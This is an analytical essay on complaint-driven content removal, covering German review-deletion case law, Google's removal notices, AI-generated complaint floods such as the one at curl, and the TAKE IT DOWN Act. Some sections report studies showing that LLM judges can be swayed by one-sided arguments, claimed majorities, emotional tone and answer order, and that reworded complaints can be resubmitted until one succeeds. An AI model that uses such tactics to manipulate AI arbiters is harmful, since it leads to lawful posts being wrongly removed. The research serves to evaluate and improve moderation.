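Removing posts was supposed to reduce hatred, but the complaint figures don't show whether it did. A rise in complaints could mean more hate, more people knowing about the complaint form, or more determined complainants. Eifert concluded that the law had largely achieved its aims because networks now handled complaints better. Griffin objects that better handling was only a means of reducing hatred. She interviewed seven people from civil-society groups that work against online hate. They saw little effect on the amount of hate speech or how many people saw it, and three thought the law missed too much by exempting smaller networks. Seven interviews can't measure a trend, and these groups see the worst cases.

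The economists Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared German Twitter users with Austrian ones, whom the law didn't cover, and found that German posts about migration became less hateful. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz also found a decline in hateful posts, along with fewer attacks on refugees in places where far-right social media had more followers. These results suggest that the law had an effect even though networks rejected most complaints, but they don't show how many lawful posts disappeared.

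The debate has since moved to the DSA. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, argues that both laws endanger free expression by leaving decisions about speech to the platforms. Her argument is legal, and testing it would require counting what platforms remove under the DSA and why. The DSA's statements of reasons should make part of that count easier because they also cover removals under platforms' own rules.

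## How did 1.6 million Google reviews come to be removed in Germany in one year?

YouTube rejected about three-quarters of the complaints it received under NetzDG, but Google Maps, which belongs to the same company, removed about 1.6 million reviews in Germany in 2025 after defamation complaints. It removed about 450 in the other 26 EU countries combined. Krantz, in *How a Google Maps update exposes altered business ratings in Germany*, attributes these figures to the Berlin Consumer Centre, an advice body, which put Germany's share of the EU total at 99.97 percent.

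The figures probably come from the EU's public database of statements of reasons, where the DSA requires large platforms to report their removals, but Krantz doesn't explain how the centre counted. They cover only removals that Google attributed to defamation law. If a café owner in Lyon reports a fake review under Google's own rules and Google deletes it, that deletion isn't among the 450, so the comparison overstates how much less likely a bad review is to be removed in France. German businesses can also report reviews under Google's rules, but they use the legal route so often because it lets them get a review removed with a one-sentence claim they don't have to prove.

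### A denial is enough

German law lets a company demand the removal of false statements of fact, and of opinions with no factual basis, that harm its business. A review platform isn't liable for such a review merely because it hosts it, but it becomes liable if it fails to look into a complaint that is specific enough. To decide whether a complaint is specific enough, courts assume it is true and ask whether the review would then be plainly unlawful. A restaurant's complaint that a reviewer was never a customer easily passes this test, because if the reviewer never ate there, their claim that the soup was cold is false and their two-star rating has no factual basis. Whether the reviewer did eat there doesn't matter at this stage.

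The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, developed this rule in cases about review sites. In March 2016 (case VI ZR 34/15), it accepted a dentist's bare denial that an anonymous reviewer had been a patient. The dentist only suspected this, but the review described no treatment that the dentist could have checked. In August 2022 (VI ZR 1244/20), the court dropped that condition. A holiday park had complained about reviews by people calling themselves "Sandra" and "Sven". These did contain details of the stay, according to Zahnärztekammer Nordrhein's *BGH urteilt gegen Bewertungsplattform* (2022), a note by a dentists' chamber, but the court held that the park didn't have to explain its denial. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes what a business has to tell the platform as "Not much". Bahr (2022), in *Neues BGH-Urteil*, a lawyer's comment,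 called the decision a turning point in the handling of critical reviews.

Lower courts have extended the rule. *Negative Bewertungen auf Google, Jameda & Co* (Morgenstern and Decker, 2026), a guide for vets, cites a 2020 decision from Karlsruhe that even a one-star rating without text can be unlawful if nobody can show that the reviewer had contact with the practice. In December 2025 a Hamburg court held that Google may not turn away a specific complaint by pointing to its own forms and standard procedures.

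In August 2024 Munich's appeal court applied the rule to a long, detailed review on Google Maps. OLG München's *Prüfpflichten eines Bewertungsportalbetreibers bei Bestreiten vom Behandlungskontakt* (2024) concerns an anonymous reviewer who wrote that a surgeon had operated on her nose twice, with poor results. The surgeon, who had done only nose operations for more than 20 years, about 300 a year, denied that she had any experience of his practice. Google refused to ask her, arguing that her review was already so detailed that an answer would add nothing, and the regional court sided with Google. The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that Google should have asked because it couldn't know whether she had been a patient. Since Google hadn't, the court assumed that she had never been one. It ordered Google to stop showing the review in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each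 breach. The order came 11 weeks after the surgeon discovered the review.

The judges questioned the surgeon in person and believed him, but nobody heard the reviewer. They conceded that a surgeon should be able to recognise a real patient from a review like this one. But they said a competitor might have made the whole story up, so the details didn't show that the patient existed. That is a fair point about one review, but if it applies to every review, a genuine reviewer gains nothing by being specific.

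The rule has narrow exceptions. A business must say more if the reviewer's identity is obvious from the review, but this doesn't oblige a surgeon to search through a large number of patient files. A business also loses its claim if it demonstrably lies about its contact with the reviewer, but catching the lie requires knowing that the reviewer was a customer, and usually only the reviewer knows that.

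Formally, the business still has to prove that there was no contact. In practice the burden reaches it last:

1. The business denies the contact.
2. The platform passes the complaint to the reviewer and asks for a reply.
3. If the reviewer doesn't reply, the platform must block the review.
4. If the reviewer sends evidence, the platform passes it on to the business, with identifying details blacked out if necessary.
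5. Only now must the business prove that the reviewer was never a customer.

A reviewer who misses an email therefore loses at the third step to a business that has proved nothing.

### Why the courts put the burden there

The courts' main reason is that German law allows people to review under a false name, so a business often can't sue the author or check whether they were a customer. OLG München added that review sites attract more attacks on people's reputations than, for example, news sites, and that their operators must expect complaints from the start.

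In a decision of 31 August 2026, Frankfurt's appeal court explained what happens to a business without this protection. Albrecht (2026) reprints the key passage in *OLG Frankfurt a.M.: Internetbewertungsportal kann als mittelbarer Störer hinsichtlich unzutreffender Bewertungen*. After a complaint about an anonymous one-star review, a company-review site asked the reviewer for proof, checked it internally and put the review back online without showing the company anything. The court found this inadequate because a company that learns only that the site is satisfied can do no more than repeat that it doesn't recognise the reviewer, which leaves it "defenceless" against the site's assurance.

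That argument is sound. A procedure is unfair to a side that sees none of the evidence, and a site could let fake reviews stay up because reviews are its business. But passing on the evidence also makes defending a review riskier for the reviewer. The woman with the nose operations, if she existed, would have had to send Google medical or billing records, knowing that an edited copy might go to the surgeon she had criticised. A small practice may be able to identify a patient from a date and an amount, even with the name blacked out.

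The Munich judges also wanted a rule that both sides could apply. They refused to require doctors to explain more than hoteliers, because a large hospital may know its patients less well than a two-room guesthouse knows its regulars. They called the platform's effort small because it only has to forward a complaint and wait. That is true of one complaint, but it leaves out the effort of the reviewer, who has to find the evidence. The judges weighed the surgeon's reputation against the burden on Google and the social value of review sites.

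### Google removes the review first

The courts require Google to ask the reviewer, and to block the review if no answer comes. Krantz describes Google taking the review down first and then writing to the reviewer, who has a fairly short time to appeal. The order makes no difference in the end if the reviewer never replies. But a reviewer who does reply has to start an appeal instead of answering a question, and the review stays offline while the appeal runs.

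Google blames the courts for the low threshold and reports that most defamation requests it receives in Germany claim the reviewer was never a customer. Google has an interest in presenting the law as the cause, but the Munich judgment supports its main point, because Google lost that case after trying to keep a review online without asking its author.

Google asks reviewers to prove that they were customers, not that their complaints are true. This makes appeals easy for a diner with a receipt, a patient with an appointment email, a gym member with a contract, or an online shopper with an order confirmation. Someone who paid cash for a stale roll at a bakery has none of these, and may only be able to describe the shop's interior or name a friend who was there. The rule therefore protects reviews of dentists fairly well, if patients are willing to use the evidence, but protects reviews of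 snack bars badly.

Krantz writes that in many cases the reviewer never appeals. As with YouTube's uploaders, this silence is poor evidence about who was right. Suppose a tenth of genuine reviewers send proof and none of the fake ones can. If 700 of every 1,000 challenged reviews are genuine, Google restores 70 and leaves 930 offline, of which 630 are genuine. If only 300 are genuine, it restores 30 and leaves 970 offline, of which 270 are genuine. Google receives only a few dozen appeals in either case, although more than two-thirds of the deletions that stand are wrong in the first and just over a quarter in the second. Nobody appears to have checked a random sample of the 1.6 million, so there is no way to tell which case is closer to the truth.

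### Deletion as a service

Although the form is free and short, many businesses pay someone else to fill it in. *Google Review Removal in Germany*, an anonymous provider's sales page, offers to remove reviews for €449 each plus tax, payable only once the review is gone. One provider's price is weak evidence about the market, but payment by result changes the decision to complain, because the business pays nothing if the review stays up.

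An owner who pays an agency €449 only if a review is removed can ignore the chance of winning. Any review that costs the business more than that is worth contesting, however weak the case. The agency bears the risk, but if each complaint takes €20 of staff time, it breaks even when one in 22 succeeds. Under a rule that requires only a denial, it can expect a much higher success rate. The fee deters complaints about mildly irritating reviews, but not about true reviews that do serious damage.

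The Munich judges knew about this trade because the surgeon's lawyer was part of it. His firm's website advertised that it could get even lawful reviews deleted by prompting the platform to open a check. The judges acknowledged the danger of abuse but held that it neither justified suspecting every complainant nor proved that the surgeon was lying. Both points are correct, but they also show why a court, which sees only one complaint at a time, is badly placed to notice a flood of them.

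Steffen Kroschwald, who directs a consumer research institute at Pforzheim University, speaks of a "deletion industry" in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Löschen von Online-Bewertungen*, a July 2026 report by the news agency dpa. He thinks some firms treat deletion as a business model rather than a means to fairness, and that reviewers often lack the time and receipts to resist. Morgenstern and Decker warn that agencies without a lawyer's licence very often break the German law on legal services, so a client's contract may be void. Their companies sell a competing package of monitoring and legal review, which gives them a reason to warn people off the cheaper offers but doesn't make their legal claim wrong.

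### Fake reviews are cheap too

Posting a fake review is as easy as posting a true one. The target then has to notice it and show that something did not happen. A bar that takes cash from 200 people a night can't prove that a reviewer called "Sven" wasn't one of them. Morgenstern and Decker list rejected job applicants, competitors and friends of unhappy customers among the people who write fake reviews, and note that one very bad review can affect a practice's image more than many good ones.

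According to the company ReviewForest, some scammers post fake bad reviews, or threaten to, and then offer to make them disappear for a fee. Google now tries to block such posts before they appear. When a profile gets a sudden rush of reviews, Google deletes the fakes, briefly stops accepting new reviews and tells the owner.

Google blocked or removed 292 million reviews that broke its rules in 2025, according to the company's review of the year, published on 16 April 2026 and cited in Mittelstand Cafe's *Google-Bewertungen* (2026). People shared more than a billion reviews that year, so Google blocked or removed between a fifth and three-tenths of the reviews people submitted, depending on whether the billion includes the blocked ones. The 292 million is more than 180 times the number of German defamation removals, but it covers spam of every kind and isn't limited to Germany. It does show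 that the problem the courts were worried about wasn't rare.

The German rule works well against extortionists. A scammer who has never been to Cologne won't send in a receipt from a restaurant there, so the owner gets the review removed by filling in a web form instead of paying. Any change that made complaints harder would also help extortionists.

Fake reviews alone don't seem to explain the German removals. Owners can buy praise as easily as rivals can post abuse, so removing fakes should also remove many positive reviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Deleting Local Reviews More Than Ever* (2025) describes an analysis by GMBapi of tens of thousands of business profiles in several countries. Deletions in English-speaking markets fell disproportionately on positive reviews, while legal complaints in Germany removed negative reviews on a large scale. There is no obvious reason for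 German fakes to be mostly negative. Hardly anyone complains about a fake five-star review, however, because the people it harms are unlikely to be watching the profile.

Deleting only the lowest ratings raises the average quickly. A restaurant with 200 reviews and an average of 4.2 stars reaches almost 4.6 if it gets 20 one-star reviews removed. Krantz points out that many people look only at places with 4.5 stars or more, so those 20 deletions can determine whether these people see the restaurant. The deletions also harm nearby competitors that left their bad reviews up.

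### The public count of removals

Since April 2026, Google has shown on German business profiles how many reviews it has removed after defamation complaints. PPC Land's *Google Maps now shows removed review counts in Germany* gives the example of a fried-chicken restaurant with 4.7 stars from 3,270 reviews and a notice that more than 250 others were removed. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the removed reviews were genuine, but if there were exactly 250, all with one star, restoring them would lower the rating to about 4.4.

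Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* explains that the number in a notice covers reviews removed in the last 365 days after a defamation complaint and not reinstated on appeal. It excludes reviews Google deleted for breaking its own rules or for other legal reasons. Google gives the number as a range, such as "two to five" or "21 to 50", and the top category is "over 250". The notice does not affect where a business appears in search results.

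The public therefore doesn't learn how many complaints Google refused, how many stars the deleted reviews had, or whether the reviewers answered the complaints. The total counts only the business's successful requests, though Krantz describes it as a count of the business's requests. A deletion drops out of the total after a year, but the review stays deleted. The word "defamation" also covers cases in which the business merely denied that the reviewer was a customer.

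The dpa report looked at more than 3,700 restaurants and hotels.

| City | Profiles with a removal notice |
|---|---|
| Berlin, Cologne, Frankfurt | Almost one in three |
| Munich, Nuremberg | About one in four |
| Leipzig, Hamburg | About one in five |
| Dresden, Magdeburg | About 15% |

About half of the businesses with a notice had lost between one and 20 reviews in the year, and another fifth had lost between 21 and 50. Most businesses in every city had no notice, although they could have used the same form. Several owners told dpa that they leave fair criticism up, some because they think a spotless profile looks suspicious.

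Businesses have gone to court to have the notice removed. Pfitzer (2026), in *Hinweis auf entfernte Bewertungen*, describes two cases, both in interim proceedings. In June 2026, Cologne's appeal court allowed a notice of six to ten removals on a doctor's profile. In September, Munich's appeal court ruled against a law firm that had complained about three reviews, which it said came from people who had never been clients. Its profile then carried the notice "two to five reviews removed due to defamation complaints". The firm objected that readers would think its clients had insulted it, or that it went after critics without cause. The judges found the notice true and neutrally worded. They thought users had a legitimate interest in comparing the number of deletions with the total number of reviews, or one provider with another, and that the firm had to accept that some might draw unkind conclusions.

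If the firm's account is right, it was penalized for having three fake reviews removed. The notice discourages complaints, in line with the model, but it penalizes justified and unjustified complaints equally. The first removal hurts a business most because it makes the notice appear. A business with 21 removals can add 29 more without changing the notice, and removals beyond 250 don't change it either, so the businesses that complain most have the least reason to stop.

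An owner who worries about the notice can also report a review as spam first, because deletions under Google's own rules don't count towards it. Critics suspected platforms of a similar "flight" into house rules under NetzDG, though here the complainant would be the one escaping. A spam report should work less often than a legal complaint, because Google has to find a breach of its rules and can't rely on the reviewer's silence.

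Lawyers have already changed their advice. Pfitzer recommends challenging obvious fakes but weighing each complaint, since a single genuine bad review may do less harm than a lasting notice. Morgenstern and Decker likewise tell vets to contest only clearly unlawful reviews. If businesses follow this advice, removals should fall in 2026 and the remaining complaints should be better founded. Businesses may not follow it, however, and no comparison of removals before and after April 2026 seems to be public yet.

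### When the evidence is missing

Networks rejected most NetzDG complaints even though the maximum fine was far higher than the €250,000 that Google risks for defying an order about one review, so the size of the penalty can't explain why the two cases differ. If a moderator read a reported post and found nothing unlawful in it, the post stayed up. When a business complains that a reviewer was never a customer, Google doesn't know whether the visit took place, and the courts require it to assume that it didn't if the reviewer doesn't answer.

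## What changes when AI writes the complaints and AI decides them?

A German restaurant owner can get a review removed with one sentence, so a chatbot saves the owner almost no work. It saves far more where complainants are expected to give reasons. Under the DSA, a notice should explain why the item is illegal, and a complaint to an ombudsman can be several pages long. People who lacked the skill or patience to write such documents can now produce them in seconds, and a platform can use a model to read and decide them almost as fast.

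### Writing, judging and answering

Writing gets cheaper for nearly every complaint, because a complaint consists of words and the complainant rarely has to attach anything.

AI makes deciding complaints as cheap as writing them, but only when the arbiter can find the answer in the item itself. Four or five minutes of a moderator's time cost about €1.50. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two answers, and the five models from 2026 cost between 0.03 and 0.73 US cents per decision. A takedown decision usually involves more reading, but even at ten times that price a model would cost less than the moderator. That helps when the item is a swastika or a complete copy of a film, but not when it is a restaurant review that says the soup was cold, because the review doesn't show whether it was.

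AI reduces the effort of answering a complaint less than the effort of filing or deciding one. Suppose Google removes 100 genuine reviews after complaints. Fifty reviewers never open the message, 25 open it but have no proof, 15 have proof but are put off by having to write an appeal, and ten appeal. A free and perfect writing assistant would help only the 15, so at most 25 reviews would be restored instead of ten. An assistant with access to the reviewer's inbox could do more, by spotting the message and finding a booking confirmation, but it can't produce a receipt for a cash payment. AI also doesn't reduce the risk of giving an angry complainant a home address, which a counter-notice under US law requires. A restaurant owner can use the same assistant to complain about every one-star and two-star review on the profile.

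### Where AI-written complaints are piling up

Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has reported a small but well-documented case of AI-written takedown notices. Its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that in the second half of 2025, staff processed 838 notices from a firm called Enforcity that they could not act on. The notices targeted material that WordPress.com did not host, and they kept coming after Automattic had explained this. Automattic suspects that clients pay such firms for each report, right or wrong. Enforcity's service costs $29 a month, according to AI Productivity's *WordPress.com Rejects 86% of DMCA Notices as AI-Powered Abuse Surges*. Enforcity paused briefly in early 2026 and then resumed, saying that it had refined its process.

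The 838 notices averaged between four and five a day, few enough for one employee to read. They brought down no lawful posts because the pages they named did not exist, but they made people with valid notices wait longer. WordPress.com was already sceptical, since only 27 percent of the notices it has processed since 2014 led to any removal. A host that trusted its senders would have fared worse if the notices had named real pages.

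Automated copyright takedown requests have removed unrelated pages from Google Search results, according to a 404 Media report that Pixel Envy's *Automated Copyright Takedown Requests Are the Bane of the Civilized Web* discusses. People who sell pictures and videos on services like OnlyFans hire firms to find copies and request their removal, and some of the firms automate the work. Other automated systems then review the requests.

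Public bodies receive far more AI-written text than these examples involve, though the evidence that AI causes the increase is weaker. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan, collects 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions, most of them the result of language models producing text with little effort. The cases include freedom-of-information requests, planning objections and civil court claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. A case counted if a public body or a credible observer attributed a surge to AI, and an overworked office has some reason to blame AI.

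Individual reports fit the pattern. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party told *The Guardian* that half of the emails the team received involved AI, up from a small number in 2024 (Kommersant, *The Guardian*, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has seen a surge in complaints as people use AI to compile them, has asked for "something short and to the point" (Brennan, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, 2026). Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman rose by more than half between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists housing reform and greater awareness of tenants' and buyers' rights as causes alongside AI, so AI's share of the rise is unknown.

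Buck (2026), in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, grants that AI helps consumers express legitimate concerns, but objects that it also produces long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them. Buck runs a firm in a business that receives such complaints, which is a reason to discount the tone but not the difference between five minutes and five days.

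### What happened to curl

Software bug reports offer the best data, because someone eventually checks whether each report is true. The free data-transfer program curl runs on perhaps 30 billion devices, and from 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, records on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the share of correct reports fell from more than 15 percent to less than 5 percent in 2025, as people began to submit AI-written reports in bulk. The false reports were long and plausible, and some took a long time to disprove.

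Stenberg tried several defences, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. A form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. He ended the payments in January 2026, and fewer reports came in.

It came back within weeks, with no money on offer. By mid-2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, but the reports were better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share back at 15 to 16 percent, with signs of AI in nearly every report. Better tools had restored the quality of the reports without reducing the work. Doubling the volume while raising the confirmed share from 5 to 15 percent still leaves about 80 percent more unconfirmed reports, and someone has to read each one. Confirmed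 reports take even more work, because someone also has to write the fix.

It isn't clear why curl suffered so much. Stenberg suspects the payments, but Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no meaningful increase in the same period. The second flood came when there were no payments. AI makes a flood possible, but something else, perhaps a project's fame, determines which projects get one.

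Platforms face a harder problem than curl does. Stenberg's team can test a reported flaw against the code, and an unchecked report changes nothing in the program, whereas an unchecked takedown complaint may bring the item down.

AI help could in principle make complaints better founded. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people. Participants saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had to report the illegal ones under the right provision with reasons. One group worked unaided, another saw a single AI suggestion with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with AI help received correct assistance on one illegal post and deliberately wrong assistance on the other.

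The single suggestion made people faster when it was correct, but their reasons were no better than unaided participants' and sometimes worse. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often. Chatbots usually give the quick, confident kind of help, so notices written with AI will probably arrive faster without being better reasoned. The experiment did not cover people who want a lawful post removed and use AI to make the request more convincing.

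### The same model on worse complaints

A model's error rates may stay the same while its removals become much less reliable. For instance, a model could catch 90 percent of the unlawful posts and wrongly remove 10 percent of the lawful ones in both sets of complaints from the earlier example of 10,000 unwelcome posts.

| Complaints the model receives | Unlawful posts removed | Lawful posts removed | Share of removals that are right |
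|---|---|---|---|
| 600 unlawful, 100 lawful (filing costs €100) | 540 | 10 | 98% |
| 950 unlawful, 3,000 lawful (filing costs €1) | 855 | 300 | 74% |
| 1,000 unlawful, 9,000 lawful (every unwelcome post) | 900 | 900 | 50% |

A developer who tested the model on complaints made when complaining was hard would measure 98 percent and might deploy it on that basis. Once AI makes complaining easy, the mix of complaints changes and a quarter of the removals are wrong. Repeating the original test would still give 98 percent, because the model hasn't changed.

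In the table, each complainant tries only once. Someone with a writing assistant can reword a failed complaint and send it again. If each version had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrongly accepted, at least one of ten versions would succeed 65 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that rejects a weak claim will often reject its paraphrase, but each retry takes the complainant almost no time or money.

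### Twenty reports, or one report twenty times

Reports carry information, and an arbiter should use it. Suppose one post in 100 of a certain kind is unlawful, so the odds that a given post is unlawful are 1 to 99, and that people are twice as likely to report an unlawful post as a lawful one. Each report then doubles the odds. After seven reports, the post is more likely unlawful than lawful. After 20, the odds that it is unlawful are about 10,600 to 1.

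The multiplication is valid only if the reporters decided independently. If one group agreed to report the post and sent all 20 reports, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds that the post is unlawful are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 percent. If four independent groups sent five each, the probability is about 14 percent. Conversely, an arbiter that mistakes 20 independent reporters for one group will leave up a post that is almost certainly unlawful.

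Moderators used to recognise a campaign by its identical wording. But a language model can write 20 complaints in 20 styles, and Stenberg found that new accounts are easy to open. Even a small deception can work on a cautious platform, because at the 3.8 percent threshold from the earlier example, two reports that look independent are enough for removal.

Asking a second model raises the same problem, because two models that agree may share a weakness. Lukassen and colleagues tested two kinds of model and found that they tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95.

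### Deciding after hearing one side

When a model makes the first decision on a complaint, it usually has the item and the complainant's account of it. The poster's explanation, licence or receipt arrives later, if at all. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how one-sided argument affects models acting as judges. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Each of 20 model set-ups first decided a case from the facts alone, then received the facts again with an argument for the side it had ruled against.

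The six set-ups that used large commercial models changed between 7 and 19 percent of their rulings. The other 14, which used smaller or openly downloadable models, changed between 29 and 93 percent. Most of the models date from 2025. These were hard cases with no agreed answer, so a changed ruling was not necessarily a mistake, and rulings in plain takedown cases should change less often. The gap still matters to a platform that wants to decide millions of complaints cheaply, because the cheaper models changed their rulings more often.

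Arguing back was sometimes even more effective. In another version, the model saw its own earlier ruling and then a reply that argued against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 55 or 66 percent of its rulings, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it, compared with 11 or 18 percent when it saw only the argument. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 6 and 11 percent. Whether a complainant can overturn a refusal by replying may therefore depend on the model.

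Hearing both sides helps, but the result then depends partly on how well each side is argued. Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for each party and gave each judge one argument from each side. With the large commercial models as judges, the stronger advocate in the most lopsided pairing won 66 to 79 percent of the time, even though sides were assigned at random. Swapping the order of the parties changed the result in 11 to 18 percent of trials for these judges, and in 58 percent for the least stable small model. In a takedown dispute, the complainant may have a paid service to write its argument, while the poster may send only a few irritated lines.

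Legal substance had some influence on the judges, which is somewhat reassuring. A weak advocate won more often when the researchers gave it a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Submissions that rested mainly on the wording of a law did better than those that rested on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may appeal to purpose only when they have no better argument. But if the judges do prefer arguments from wording, that favours a complainant who cites a paragraph over a poster who says that the removal is unfair.

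### Tone, citations and claimed majorities

Lukassen and colleagues tested smaller cues that should have no influence. Their judges were seven language models and eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer without writing text and cost about a fortieth as much. Each judge compared pairs of answers, one known to be better, first without a cue and then with it. The researchers called a judge biased if, after allowing for sampling error, adding the cue changed at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did.

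| Cue | Typed decision models biased (of 8) | 2026 language models biased (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that 60 to 90% of people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| A famous model's name on the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| The two answers swap places | 8 | 0 |

A complaint that mentions thousands of other offended users should therefore have little effect on a good current language model, but it could work on a cheaper decision model built on the same language model. Claiming that a majority agreed changed 6 in 100 verdicts by the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 in 100 by two decision models built on it. Every judge had instructions to ignore the order of the answers, but the decision models still reacted to it.

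Earlier work had found that models trusted fake citations, but in these tests the decision models marked an answer down for having one. Their typical accuracy rose from 66 to 81 percent when the fake citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41 percent when it was on the better one. The 2026 language models also marked down good answers that had fake citations. Some of the invented sources were implausible, so this may have been sound judgement. These tests don't show how a model would treat a genuine statute.

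Emotional language reduced accuracy the most. When the researchers had the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99 to 42 percent, and the 2026 language models were biased as well. The answers concerned mathematics and science, and the rewriting may have made them less clear. But if the effect carries over to disputes about posts, it hurts people who write while upset. That might include a reviewer whose truthful account of a botched operation has just been taken down, but not the software that writes a complainant's case.

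### The case for a machine that reads everything

These weaknesses should be weighed against what platforms did before. In the earlier example, the platform that removed every reported post was right in only 24 percent of its removals, while a model that judged nine in ten complaints correctly was right in 74 percent of its removals on the same complaints. Checking complaints this way was worth 16 cents per complaint, and a model costs a fraction of that.

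If people spent one minute on each of the more than five billion removal requests that Google Search received in 2025, the work would take about 49,000 full-time reviewers. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, a 2026 language model could make that many decisions for between $1.5 million and $36 million. Fetching and reading whole web pages would cost more, but a model that opened the page would have little trouble telling a film called *The House of Usher* from a song by Usher. An arbiter that reads every item can also catch mistakes against small sites.

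Models may also ignore things that sway people. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the precedent favoured the defendant and whether he seemed remorseful or contemptuous, though his attitude had no legal relevance. The human judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight than it deserved. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as law students had done in another run of the experiment. Tests on many other models gave largely the same result.

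Sekwenz and colleagues describe language models as a growing part of moderation, used to detect harmful posts in many languages and to draft the statements of reasons that the DSA requires. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) notes that when a platform changes a rule, it can give the model the new text, whereas older classifiers need fresh examples and retraining. The study also lists unsolved problems, including the context around a post, harmful material behind a link, and the cost of checking posts as they appear.

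In the EU, a person must still supervise appeals, though a model can sort them and suggest an outcome. In the experiment on reporting, people did worse with a single wrong suggestion than with arguments on both sides, and a moderator with a queue to clear may also do worse.

A model that follows flawed rules faithfully can make bad decisions. If it applied the German case law on reviews without error, it would still remove a truthful review whenever the diner missed the platform's message about the complaint. It would apply the same rule to every complaint, at any hour, for less than a cent each.

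## When is it right to remove first and ask afterwards?

A person who finds a nude photograph of herself online needs a complaint procedure that is free, fast and easy to use. If a moderator takes a week to consider her request, strangers can save the picture and post it elsewhere, and her colleagues or family may see it, and removing it then won't undo any of this.

Any burden of complaining also falls on her, and the person who posted the picture bears none of it. If it is on 40 sites and each request takes half an hour, she needs 20 hours to request the removal of copies that took minutes to post. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (May 2026) notes that AI lets a harasser make many different fakes, each of which she would have to report. Complaining can also expose her again, because she has to send identifying details to a company whose data security she can't judge. The Regulatory Review's *The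 Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) calls this risk secondary victimisation.

Making complaints harder to file also deters justified ones, 350 of them in the earlier example of 10,000 unwelcome posts. With intimate images, the people who gave up might be the worst harmed, and might include teenagers hiding the matter from their parents.

Platforms have also left up material of this kind after complaints. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, researchers reported deepfake nudes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) to X in 2024, and X failed to remove them.

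### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. The removal requirement applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts, and to sites that regularly publish such images. It exempts email, internet access providers and sites that mostly publish material they select themselves.

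Only the person in the image, or someone they authorise, may make a request. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The Act requires no oath, fee or identity document. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, says in its guidance that the duty covers AI-made images as well as real ones and that each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

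A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The protection refers to "facts or circumstances" that make unlawful publication apparent, so a bare request may not always be enough to qualify. Law firms still read the protection as a reason to remove, and Latham & Watkins advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful. The Act gives no matching protection for a good-faith refusal, though it punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply". If refusing carries a 1 percent risk of one penalty and a wrongful removal costs the platform $2, its own removal threshold falls to about 0.4 percent.

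The poster has almost no role in the removal process. The Act provides no counter-notice, doesn't require the platform to tell the poster about the removal or to restore a lawful image, and sets no penalty for a false request. In its guidance, the FTC tells platforms to give complainants a tracking number and to explain any refusal, but doesn't mention the poster.

The Act's removal duty also covers some images that are not a crime to post. Publishing an adult's intimate image is not a crime under the Act if it shows a matter of public concern, but the removal section has no such exception. If a social media user posts a photograph of a minister in bed with a lobbyist, the minister can apparently demand its removal even though posting it was legal.

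### What has happened since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to remind large companies of their duties. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation and pornography, names 15 of them, including Meta, Apple, TikTok and X. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one.

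The FTC also sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs. Its template letter said that staff had identified "potential violations" and had reason to believe the company was breaking the law, which is an accusation, not a finding.

Indicator checked 16 platforms between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report deepfake nudes on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account. Having a form also doesn't prove that a platform acts on the reports it receives.

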